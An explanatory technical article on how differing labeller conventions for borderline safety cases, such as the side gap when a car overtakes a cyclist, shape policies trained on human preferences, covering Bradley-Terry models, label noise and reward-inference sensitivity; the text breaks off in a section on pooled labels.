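# How labeller differences on ambiguous safety cases change the behaviour of robots and vehicles trained on human preferences

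## Preference labels, learned policies and ambiguous cases

Preference-based training uses people's judgements of behaviour to teach a robot or vehicle how to act. The people who judge, called labellers, might watch two recordings of a robot arm laying a table and say which went better, or watch a car change lanes and say whether the manoeuvre was acceptable. A learning algorithm uses many such judgements to derive a policy, which is the rule that maps what the machine observes, such as camera images and its own speed, to what it does next. In some recent work on robots and driving, the labeller is another AI model.

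Engineers use preference labels because a formula that scores behaviour is hard to write, but people who could not write one can often recognise good driving when they see it. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind much of this work, needs a reward, which is a number for how well the machine is doing. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable reward would be for a household robot or for a car on a busy city street. They also warn that a formula that looks well defined can produce unexpected behaviour once an algorithm optimises it hard.

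Nearly all labellers reject a manoeuvre that ends in a collision, but competent, careful labellers give different labels to ambiguous cases. Each follows a labelling convention, a rule for deciding such cases, which may be written down or may just be a habit. How much one labeller's convention affects the way a car drives depends on what is done with the labels afterwards.

### From recordings to a policy

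*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training process that much later work follows. A policy acts in a simulator, and the system records its behaviour. The system then shows a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person says which is better. An algorithm uses these answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives higher scores to the kind of clip the person preferred. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the total predicted score. The improved policy produces new clips, and all these steps run in parallel.

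Training a policy on human preferences requires few labels. For a set of simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task, and across their experiments with human labellers, the labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This makes the method attractive, but it also means that the reward model extends whatever rule the labeller applied to a few hundred clips to many situations nobody has looked at.

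Small design choices in the labelling screen determine whether and how an ambiguous case enters the data. The contractors in the 2017 experiments read one or two sentences about each task and chose the remaining criteria themselves. Besides picking the better of two clips, they could answer that the clips were equally good, which the system stored as half a vote for each, or that they could not compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair. The same ambiguous pair could therefore be recorded as a firm preference or a tie, or be left out, depending on how readily the labeller admitted doubt.

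Kaufmann and colleagues list the practical benefits of keeping the reward model separate from the policy: engineers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and let the policy practise on behaviour that nobody has labelled. The separation also lets researchers studying labeller differences check whether a labelling convention reached the reward model and, separately, whether it went on to affect the driving.

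Current systems train policies differently from the 2017 method. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trains real robot arms to fold shorts and plate toast. It keeps the fitted reward model but learns from stored recordings, because the 2017 style of policy training needs too many trials for physical hardware. Driving programmes usually begin by imitating expert drivers and refine the result afterwards. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this later stage and explains that imitation alone is not enough, partly because small errors build up over a drive, and partly because two trajectories can be equally close to the expert's path even when one of them brakes hard for no reason.

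Most of the preference methods in that survey leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the standard technique, raises the probability that the policy produces the preferred trajectory and lowers the probability of the rejected one, relative to the policy learned by imitation. The labels therefore change the policy directly, and there is no reward model to inspect. The labels do not always come from people. Yang and colleagues describe systems that build their pairs from rule-based safety scores, moments when an expert driver took over, or the judgements of a vision-language model (a model that handles images and text together). *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often abstain on visually difficult comparisons, and it therefore selects pairs that the model can tell apart. This selection could easily also remove some of the pairs on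 which careful people differ about safety, although those are not necessarily the pairs that are hard to see.

### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference comparison is a label that says which of two behaviours is better. In driving, *DriveCritic* (2025) uses comparisons between two candidate trajectories for the same scene and trains a vision-language model to reproduce the human choice. To get from such answers to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

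P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to the two behaviours. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

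Training uses the formula in reverse, finding the scores that make the labellers' answers most probable. If 73 of 100 answers favour A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1. The formula does not include who gave each answer. One labeller who wavers and picks A 73 times out of 100 therefore produces the same data as 73 people who are sure of A and 27 who are equally sure of B, and the fitted scores give A a modest lead in both cases.

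To allow for carelessness, the 2017 system also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. This is a reasonable model of random label errors, which are equally likely in either direction and don't depend on a convention, but a poor one for someone who always prefers the more cautious manoeuvre in doubtful cases, because that person's answers all lean the same way.

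Torne and colleagues point out that when one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which a labeller should prefer overall, because the answer depends on how the labeller weighs speed against safety. Their method lets people name the qualities they are judging ("speed", "carefulness") and give a preference on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, it beat methods based on overall preferences or bare success labels by 38 percentage points. The method also changed how the policy used the labels, so the gain does not measure the harm done by ambiguity alone. A labeller who judges only "safety" still has to decide what distance is too close.

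### Accept/reject labels and cost thresholds

An accept/reject label records whether one behaviour stayed within acceptable bounds, whereas a comparison only ranks two behaviours. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This may be fine at low speed, but the same deviation is not acceptable on a clear road at high speed, or in bad weather. Time spent out of lane is easy to measure, but no fixed limit on it fits every case, though a person can still watch the drive and judge whether it was acceptable.

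Labels of this kind feed a constrained problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

Reward might measure progress towards the destination and cost anything undesirable on the way, with the threshold d set to the highest average cost the designers will tolerate. In the textbook version, an engineer supplies both the cost function and the threshold, but an algorithm that has only labels must infer them.

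*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats the label "safe" as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the safety threshold, whose learned cost is set to zero. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(C)), where C is the learned cost of the behaviour being judged. A cost of −1 gives a 73% chance of the label "safe", a cost of zero gives 50%, and a cost of 1 gives 27%. Which behaviour has a cost of zero depends on the labeller's convention for what counts as safe.

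A learned constraint can be too loose, and so allow an unsafe policy, even when every label is right and every labeller agrees. The same paper points out that the Bradley-Terry model ranks trajectories well but estimates the sizes of their costs poorly, and the constraint is on the average cost, which depends on those sizes. Suppose the threshold is 1, nine out of ten drives have a cost of 0, and the tenth, a collision that sets off further trouble, has a cost of 20. The average is 2, so the policy should fail. If the model ranks all ten drives correctly but gives the worst one a cost of 5, the average falls to 0.5 and the policy passes. Li and colleagues respond by pushing the learned cost of rejected trajectories some distance above the threshold.

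Low and colleagues avoid the hidden threshold by constraining the acceptance rate directly. In their main experiments, at least 90% of the policy's trajectories should be labelled "acceptable". The labeller's rule determines what counts as acceptable, while the engineer sets how often the policy must achieve it. A verdict on a whole drive does not show where it went wrong, but if a labeller accepts the first 20 steps and rejects the first 40, the violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40. The method therefore estimates how much each step lowers the chance of acceptance, and the policy learns to avoid the steps that lower it most.

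Researchers often use the simulator to produce labels for benchmarking. Low and colleagues derive theirs from a cost function hidden from the learning algorithm, though they also run tests with noisy labels and a small study with people. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) also labels with the benchmark's own cost function, to keep labeller error out of the results. This is sensible for testing an algorithm, but it leaves no ambiguous cases, because one cost function with one limit settles every case.

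### Why labellers differ

The most useful account of why labels differ comes from research on text rather than robots. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied people and language models who judged whether chatbot replies were safe. It separates three causes of disagreement: slips in carrying out the task, instructions that leave room for interpretation, and differences in values. In the paper, "safety policy" means a written or internal rule for labelling, not a policy that drives a car.

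The paper's human data come from 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some labellers misapplied the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply, and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions were at fault there, because they did not say whether changing the subject was good enough. Disagreements over values are harder to identify. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot amiably changed the subject to the wonders of nature. Millennial labellers tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. The paper does not claim that age caused the difference.

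Disagreements between labellers need different remedies depending on their cause. Labelling slips call for training and quality control, vague instructions need clearer wording, and differences in values require a decision about whose view should count. Majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vague wording and differing values can be hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

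Some labelling mistakes are systematic. The people who judged the whole conversation did so consistently, and a misunderstanding that someone applies every time works like a convention. Conventions can also be detected in the labels. On one text dataset, the researchers fitted simple rules of the form "unsafe if it contains X and Y" to the labels of five language models and to the original human labels. The rules matched 71% to 91% of the judgements, depending on the set of labels. The fit is imperfect, but far too regular for the differences between labellers to be mere noise. These data cannot show whether driving labels are as regular.

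### Asking for a view or giving a rule

Whoever commissions the labels has some control over how much labellers differ. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive labelling, which asks labellers for their own view, and prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a given rule. Descriptive labels show how opinion varies, while prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants a model to behave in one specified way. The paper objects to collecting labels without deliberately choosing either approach, because the resulting dataset is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

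They tested the difference on hate speech by having 60 labellers, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning complete agreement.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
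| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, people who received a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. If that carries over to driving, labellers told to "mark unsafe overtakes" would in effect give their own opinions, whatever the instruction's author intended. The finding may not fully apply, since it is easier to write a rule about a distance in metres than about hatefulness. High agreement also shows only that people applied the same rule, which may be a bad one, though outsiders can at least read an explicit guideline and object to it.

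Even detailed guidelines have gaps, which labellers fill with their own judgement, and the finished dataset rarely shows where they did so. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. If a recorded overtake is labelled "unsafe", someone reading the label later cannot tell whether the labeller checked the distance between the vehicles against a written limit or relied on their own impression.

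### A car overtakes a cyclist

In one example, a car travelling at about 45 km/h overtakes a cyclist on a two-lane road in dry weather. The policy chooses the side gap, which is the distance between the car and the cyclist as they draw level. Every labeller calls a gap under 1.0 metre unsafe and a gap of 1.5 metres or more safe, but they disagree about the ambiguous gaps in between. A strict labeller marks them all unsafe, a lenient labeller marks them all safe, and others draw a line within the range, for example at 1.2 metres.

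The numbers are simplified but close to real rules. In the Australian state of Victoria, drivers passing cyclists must leave 1 metre in speed zones up to 60 km/h and 1.5 metres in faster ones, according to the Transport Accident Commission's page *The laws*. Britain's road rules changed on 29 January 2022, according to the government's notice *The Highway Code*. The new wording, quoted in Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph (48 km/h). An overtake at 45 km/h with a gap of 1.2 metres in a 50 km/h zone therefore meets the Victorian minimum but not the British one, so labellers from Melbourne and Manchester could give the same recording opposite labels even if they watched it with equal care.

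Either kind of label can capture the difference. For an accept/reject label, the labeller watches the overtake at 1.2 metres and says whether it was acceptable. For a preference comparison, the labeller might see that overtake next to one in which the car waits behind the cyclist for several seconds and then passes at 1.6 metres. The lenient labeller may well prefer the quicker overtake and the strict labeller the wider one. The task itself favours the narrow gap, because a car that gives more room has to move further into the oncoming lane and so wait longer for it to clear.

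## Theory: how one labeller's rule for borderline cases reaches the policy

A car that overtakes cyclists to save time will take the narrowest gap its labels allow. To put numbers on this, suppose each extra metre of side gap costs 4 seconds of waiting on average. Let g be the gap and c the narrowest gap the labeller accepts. The policy then has a simple problem to solve:

minimise 4g, subject to: g ≥ c

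The solution is g = c, so the car passes at 1.5 metres under the strict labeller and at 1.0 metre under the lenient one. If the 4 seconds per metre were changed to 1 or 10, the car would still pass at the smallest distance the labeller accepts.

### A few labels move every overtake

Suppose the training set holds 10,000 clips, and 4% of them show a gap in the disputed range of 1.0 to 1.5 metres. Replacing the lenient labeller with the strict one changes only those 400 labels, but the policy then leaves 0.5 metres more room in every overtake because it applies one learned limit everywhere.

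An ordinary accuracy check barely reveals this. A model that has learned the lenient rule perfectly still agrees with the strict labeller on 96% of the clips, which most engineers would consider a good score. But the clips show gaps of all sizes, while the trained car always overtakes at the same gap size. The strict labeller would reject every one of those overtakes.

The share of clips in the disputed band hardly matters either. A band with 1% of the clips would produce the same half-metre difference, provided it held enough clips to locate the labeller's line. Four hundred clips spread evenly over half a metre lie 1.25 millimetres apart, and even 40 would locate the line to within little more than a centimetre.

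Real systems are less exact. A neural network fits a gradual transition where the labeller applies a sharp cutoff, training rarely finds the exact optimum, and no car holds its gap to the centimetre. A whole dataset also seldom follows one labeller's rule, and when labellers differ, someone must decide how to pool their labels. The basic prediction still held in a threshold experiment with simulated labellers.

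### Random errors leave the limit in place

A careless labeller can change far more labels than this without affecting how the car drives. Suppose careful labelling marks a given gap unsafe with probability q, and each label then flips by mistake with probability p. The gap ends up labelled unsafe if a correct "unsafe" label stays as it is or a correct "safe" label flips.

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = (1 − 2p)q + p

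When q is one half, the result is one half for any p. As long as p is below one half, values of q above one half stay above it and values below stay below. With p = 0.2, for example, a q of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a q of 0.1 becomes 0.26. The learned limit is the gap at which both labels are equally likely, so it does not move, even though about 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are now wrong. The change of convention altered 400 labels and moved the limit by half a metre.

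Random errors increase the number of labels needed. In this example, they shrink the contrast between the safe and unsafe sides to 60% of what it was. The number of labels needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the contrast, so the engineers need nearly three times as many.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends this argument to more than two labels and to deep networks with unlimited data. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that label errors leave the best classifier unchanged if and only if they leave the most likely label unchanged in every case. A change of convention violates this condition because it switches the most likely label inside the disputed band from "safe" to "unsafe".

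In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turn the same idea into a measure called relative signal strength. For two labels it is (q′ − ½)/(q − ½), where q′ is the same probability as q but in the flawed labels, and negative values count as zero. Random flips at p = 0.2 give 0.6 for every clip, while a changed convention gives 1 outside the band and 0 inside it. If a share ε of cases has little or no signal, in the worst case no learning method can get its excess error below ε/2, however much data it has. Training as usual, with no correction for the flawed labels, keeps excess error within ε plus a term that shrinks with more data.

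For the cyclist example, that means an error of between 2% and 4% that cannot be removed. This would be a minor loss for a classifier, which has no influence over the cases it receives, but a policy's actions determine which cases arise, and here they lead to the borderline cases on which labellers disagree.

Accuracy results can therefore understate the problem. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. The networks tolerated uniform errors up to a tipping point, which in theory is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. When errors depended on the case, accuracy could fall markedly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. The most harmful errors lay far from the true boundary, where they could create a new one. A labeller's convention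 changes labels right beside the boundary, so it harms accuracy comparatively little, but it can still change every overtake a vehicle makes.

The immunity to random error also depends on the cut-off and the type of model. Low and colleagues require at least 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, so the cut-off is one rejection in ten, not one in two. If 5% of labels flip at random, a policy passes only if careful labelling would reject no more than about 5.6% of its trajectories, so the car has to drive more cautiously. If more than 10% flip, no policy can pass. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites Long and Servedio's proof that uniform random errors can make simple linear classifiers, trained in a standard way, perform about as badly as guessing.

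Preference comparisons also tolerate a good deal of randomness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random choice under the Bradley-Terry formula made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless answer. Results improved with scale along the same kind of curve as before, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that curve for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons.

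*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) points out that small errors in clear-cut comparisons can distort the scores for doubtful ones. The Bradley-Terry formula can calculate the preference between behaviours A and B from how each compares with a third behaviour, C. Suppose people prefer B to C 98% of the time and A to C 99% of the time. If the trained model puts the second figure at 98.01%, it predicts a 50% preference for A over B. If it puts that figure at 99.99%, the prediction is 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96%. Safety data contain many near-certain comparisons, because almost everyone prefers any safe manoeuvre to a collision.

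### When the task leaves slack

The convention has no effect if the car would stay out of the disputed band anyway. On a wide, empty road, the car can move fully into the other lane without waiting, and the smoothest manoeuvre might pass the cyclist at 2.0 metres. Both labellers accept this overtake. The slack, which is the distance from the nearest ambiguous case, is 0.5 metres.

Let g₀ be the gap the car would leave without safety labels. If task performance gets steadily worse as the gap moves away from g₀ in either direction, the trained car passes at g₀ or at the labeller's limit, whichever is wider.

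| Gap the task favours (g₀) | Strict labeller | Lenient labeller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.3 m | 1.5 m | 1.3 m | 0.2 m |
| 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 0 |

A fleet of cars meets all these situations. If 70% of its overtakes happen on busy roads where the task favours 0.8 metres, and 30% on empty ones where it favours 2.0 metres, the change of labeller reduces the average gap by 0.35 metres. Cyclists on the busy roads lose half a metre, while those on the empty roads are unaffected. Slack can also disappear without any change to the labels. If engineers give journey time more weight, g₀ falls, and a convention that previously had no effect may start to determine how the car drives.

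### Penalties instead of prohibitions

Many systems subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour instead of forbidding it, so the policy can break the labeller's rule when the benefit exceeds the penalty. Suppose a separate rule forbids gaps under 1.0 metre, and any other overtake that the labeller marks unsafe carries a penalty equal to 3 seconds of waiting. A strict labeller marks gaps under 1.5 metres unsafe. If passing at 1.0 metre instead of 1.5 saves 2 seconds, the car keeps to 1.5 metres. On a busier road, where the narrower gap saves 5 seconds, the car passes at 1.0 metre, as it would if a lenient labeller had trained it, even though the strict labels are still in the data.

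A flat penalty can even make the strict labeller's car more dangerous than the lenient labeller's. Suppose there is no separate rule, each metre of gap again adds 4 seconds, the penalty is equivalent to 4 seconds, and the closest physically possible pass is 0.3 metres. With strict labels, a gap of 1.5 metres adds 6 seconds, while a gap of 0.3 metres adds 1.2 seconds plus the penalty, or 5.2 in all, so the car passes at 0.3 metres. With lenient labels, the car chooses a gap of 1.0 metre, which adds only 4 seconds. Strict labels reject 1.4 metres and 0.3 metres alike, so a car that has accepted the penalty gains nothing by leaving a gap between the two. A sensible programme would penalise near-collisions separately, but an accept/reject label does not do so by itself.

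A fitted model usually gives a gradual penalty. Let the learned probability of "unsafe" fall smoothly around the labeller's line c, and let the full penalty be 20 seconds:

minimise 4g + 20q(g), where q(g) = 1 / (1 + exp((g − c)/0.05))

At the best gap, the time lost by moving slightly further out equals the penalty avoided. That happens where q(1 − q) = 0.01, so q is about 1%. The car now stays 0.23 metres beyond the line, so it passes at 1.73 metres under strict labels and 1.23 metres under lenient ones. The gaps are wider than before, but they still differ by exactly 0.5 metres, because changing c shifts the whole curve sideways.

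Random errors now have some effect because they weaken the penalty. Flipping 20% of labels reduces the margin from 0.23 to 0.20 metres, so the car passes less than 3 centimetres closer to the cyclist.

### A bound on lost value

Reinforcement-learning theory bounds the damage a wrong reward can do in tasks more complicated than choosing a gap. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by at most e at every step. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value V of a policy is its expected weighted sum of true rewards, and V̂ is the same sum with learned rewards.

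First take a single policy and score it both ways. The car does the same things in both cases, so the scores differ only through the rewards, by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which adds up to e/(1 − γ). Now compare two policies. Let π* be the best policy by the true reward and π̂ the best by the learned reward, which is the one the engineers will get. The value they lose splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

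Each outer bracket compares two scores for a single policy, so neither exceeds e/(1 − γ). The middle bracket cannot be positive because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward. The total loss is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, bound the combined effect of a wrong reward and a wrong model of how the world responds to actions. Their result improves on the older bound only for errors in that model. When only the reward is wrong, the older limit of e/(1 − γ) for a single policy is already as tight as possible.

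With a discount of 0.99 and a reward error of at most e per step, the chosen policy loses at most 200e in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so an error of 0.01 per step reduces the value by at most 2, or 2% of the maximum. At e = 0.5, the bound reaches 100 and no longer excludes any possible loss.

This bound suits labelling conventions poorly because e is the largest error at any step, not the average. Relabelling 4% of clips therefore does not make e equal to 0.04. If an "unsafe" label lowers the reward from 1 to 0, strict and lenient rewards differ by 1 throughout the disputed band, so e is 1 and the bound is 200, twice the largest possible value. If the disputed judgement arises only once in each overtake, the same derivation applied to one overtake gives a tighter bound of 2e on the loss.

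Behaviour can change even when the bound on lost value is small. Suppose passing at 1.5 metres earns 0.501 per step and passing at 1.0 metre earns 0.500. Errors of 0.001 in opposite directions reverse the order, and the car passes half a metre closer. It loses only 0.1 in value, well within the permitted 0.2, because the two gaps earn almost the same true reward. The bound limits only the loss measured by the true reward, and a cyclist may not consider the two gaps nearly equal.

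### Small errors in the model of a person

The value bound takes the reward error as given. Other research examines how large that error becomes when the learning algorithm's model of the person it learns from is slightly wrong. Most of this work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. The algorithm needs a model of how people turn aims into actions. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. But real people are short-sighted, misjudge physics and make other systematic mistakes.

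Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as one likes and would most naturally have produced those demonstrations, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest error possible.

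In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a single parameter determines whether low or high actions are good. The demonstrator's parameter favours low actions, but the demonstrator greatly overrates a tiny interval around one high action. The algorithm receives only that action, so it infers that high actions are good. The interval is so narrow that, across all possible actions, the demonstrator's behaviour almost exactly matches the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias must fall exactly on the recorded actions.

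Their good news depends on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, m, so it can have only one peak. Roughly, once a rising parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this assumption:

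average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/m) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's in the situations the person visits. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the parameter error. Because the guarantee limits the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself.

The assumption can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also show how particular biases affect the divergence. For short-sightedness, their upper limit is proportional to the error in the discount factor, divided by (1 − γ) for the model's discount factor and again by (1 − γ) for the person's. When both discount factors are near 0.99, this multiplies the error by about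 10,000, so the guarantee is very loose for patient planners.

In each of their experiments, small departures from the assumed model of the demonstrator produced small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators either undervalued the future or underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, simulated pilots misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

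Ten people then played the landing game, and many failed to allow for gravity and crashed short of the pad. A single policy, trained to imitate recordings of all ten, served as the simulated human demonstrator. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model of the demonstrator moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy.

These tests were easy, since each involved inferring only one number, such as the position of a pad or the reward for reaching a goal. Combining the ten players into one policy also removed the differences between them. Hong and colleagues measured error in the reward's parameters rather than in the resulting behaviour, because someone can always devise a new environment in which a tiny error in the reward has large consequences. Their measurements therefore don't show how much worse a spacecraft or a car would perform.

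### A more pessimistic answer

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the two rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are exactly reversed, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other does little harm.

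According to one theorem, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. For example, two people with opposite aims who hardly care about them will both act almost at random, so an observer can scarcely tell them apart. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such indifference is unlikely in practice, but prove that the problem remains when all rewards have the same fixed size.

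Two further theorems show that if the algorithm gets either the discount or the person's beliefs about how the world works even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a reward closer than 0.5 to the true one, which is about as far away as an unrelated reward would be.

A small example shows how this happens for the discount. A person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. If we add 990 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later, a discount of 0.99 makes the later loss worth 990 when the person reaches the stop. The changes cancel out, and the person's behaviour stays the same. With a discount of 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, so the detour gains 10. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour at a discount of 0.99 whether the reward contains these extra terms, yet they may change the route at 0.98. Multiplying both terms by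 a hundred makes the distortion a hundred times larger, however close the two discounts are.

Wrong beliefs about the world cause similar trouble. On a slippery grid, where a move to the right often drifts up or down, two rewards can both favour going right. On a dry grid, where every move goes as intended, one of them favours right and the other left. An observer cannot tell the two rewards apart by watching someone on the slippery grid.

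Some errors are less harmful. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the Boltzmann model tolerates a completely wrong estimate of how noisy a person's choices are. If the only aim is to recover the best policy, it also tolerates any demonstrator who tries every action occasionally and takes the best ones most often. This closely resembles the result for random label errors, where the best classifier stays the same as long as the correct label remains the most common.

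### Why the two answers differ

Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate, who use a different measure, object that doubling a reward changes its parameters but not the policies it favours, while two tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together but favour opposite policies. They also call log-concavity opaque and criticise Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether it normally holds.

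The two papers also use different standards for a guarantee. Hong and colleagues bound an average over datasets for one true reward. For Skalse and Abate, a guarantee fails if a single pair of rewards violates it, even if nearly all other pairs satisfy it. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard and that ruling out strange rewards could remove some of the counterexamples. The landing game excluded such rewards because the pad's position was the only unknown in its reward, which left no room for terms like the +990 and −1,000 above.

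The theorems and the experiments are therefore compatible. A reward with few parameters, all of them meaningful, may be fairly safe from small modelling errors. A large neural network can represent far stranger rewards, and whether its training avoids them is an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the experiments settle. The later paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning, and finds that steady improvement alone does not generally reveal what they want. A Boltzmann-type model makes it possible to limit the largest error in the reward (the e in the value bound), but the limit depends on how often the learner visits each situation.

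### From demonstrations to labels

A labeller judges behaviour instead of producing it, so results about demonstrators may not apply to labellers. Some of the difficulties may be smaller for labellers, because someone who watches a whole overtake can see how it ended, while a demonstrator has to predict what each action will lead to. But Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted only one or two seconds, so anyone judging them had to imagine what came next.

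*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a simulated example in which two people want a robot to reach the same goal, but only one believes it can move through walls. They judge short clips differently, but an algorithm that models each person's expectations recovers the same reward from both. The same method might work for a labeller who marks a 1.2-metre gap between a car and a cyclist unsafe because they overestimate how much cars swerve. It would not work if the labeller simply thinks cyclists deserve more room, because that labeller wants something different from one who accepts the gap.

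The 2023 framework of Skalse and Abate links labels to the policy more generally, since it applies to any data that depend on a reward, including preference comparisons. One of its lemmas covers models of the data that would recover the best policy if they were correct. Such a model still recovers the best policy despite an error exactly when the data match what the model would predict for some other reward with the same best policy. The lemma applies to the Bradley-Terry model when people compare complete drives from the same starting point, because their choices then determine the differences in total reward.

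If the lenient standard is the true one and a strict labeller makes the comparisons, the answers look like those of a perfectly consistent person whose reward includes a penalty for the disputed band. The strict labels do no harm unless this penalty changes the best policy. If it does, the algorithm learns the wrong behaviour, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it. This is the slack condition again, derived here without any assumption about roads or cyclists.

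Labellers may also depart from the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, even a tiny departure makes the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of items grow with the square of the number of items. For 500 items, a departure of about 0.0016 percentage points is enough. Under the exact formula, the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of items. The result assumes that the system picks pairs at random and that the departures fall where they do most harm, so it is more a warning that labelling could take many more comparisons than a prediction that it will.

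A labeller can follow a convention, however, without departing from the formula. Recent theory such as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) still assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and a strict labeller's labels can do so. The algorithm then learns that labeller's standard correctly, and the result is an error only by someone else's standard. Better models of human behaviour, which Hong and colleagues recommend, would not change this, because even a perfect model of the strict labeller produces a car that passes at 1.5 metres.

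## Theory: what happens when labellers with different rules are pooled

Most training sets contain labels from many people, and the data given to the learning algorithm usually doesn't include who gave each label. Suppose 60% of the labellers in the cyclist example are lenient and 40% are strict, and each recording goes to one of them at random. The model then has to fit both conventions at once.

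### Accept/reject labels

For any gap between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, 60% of the labels are "safe" and 40% are "unsafe". The model therefore predicts a 60% chance of acceptance throughout that range, and more labels only make this estimate more precise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when people judge the same case differently, the best least-squares prediction is the average of their judgements. In the disputed range, that average is the share of lenient labellers.

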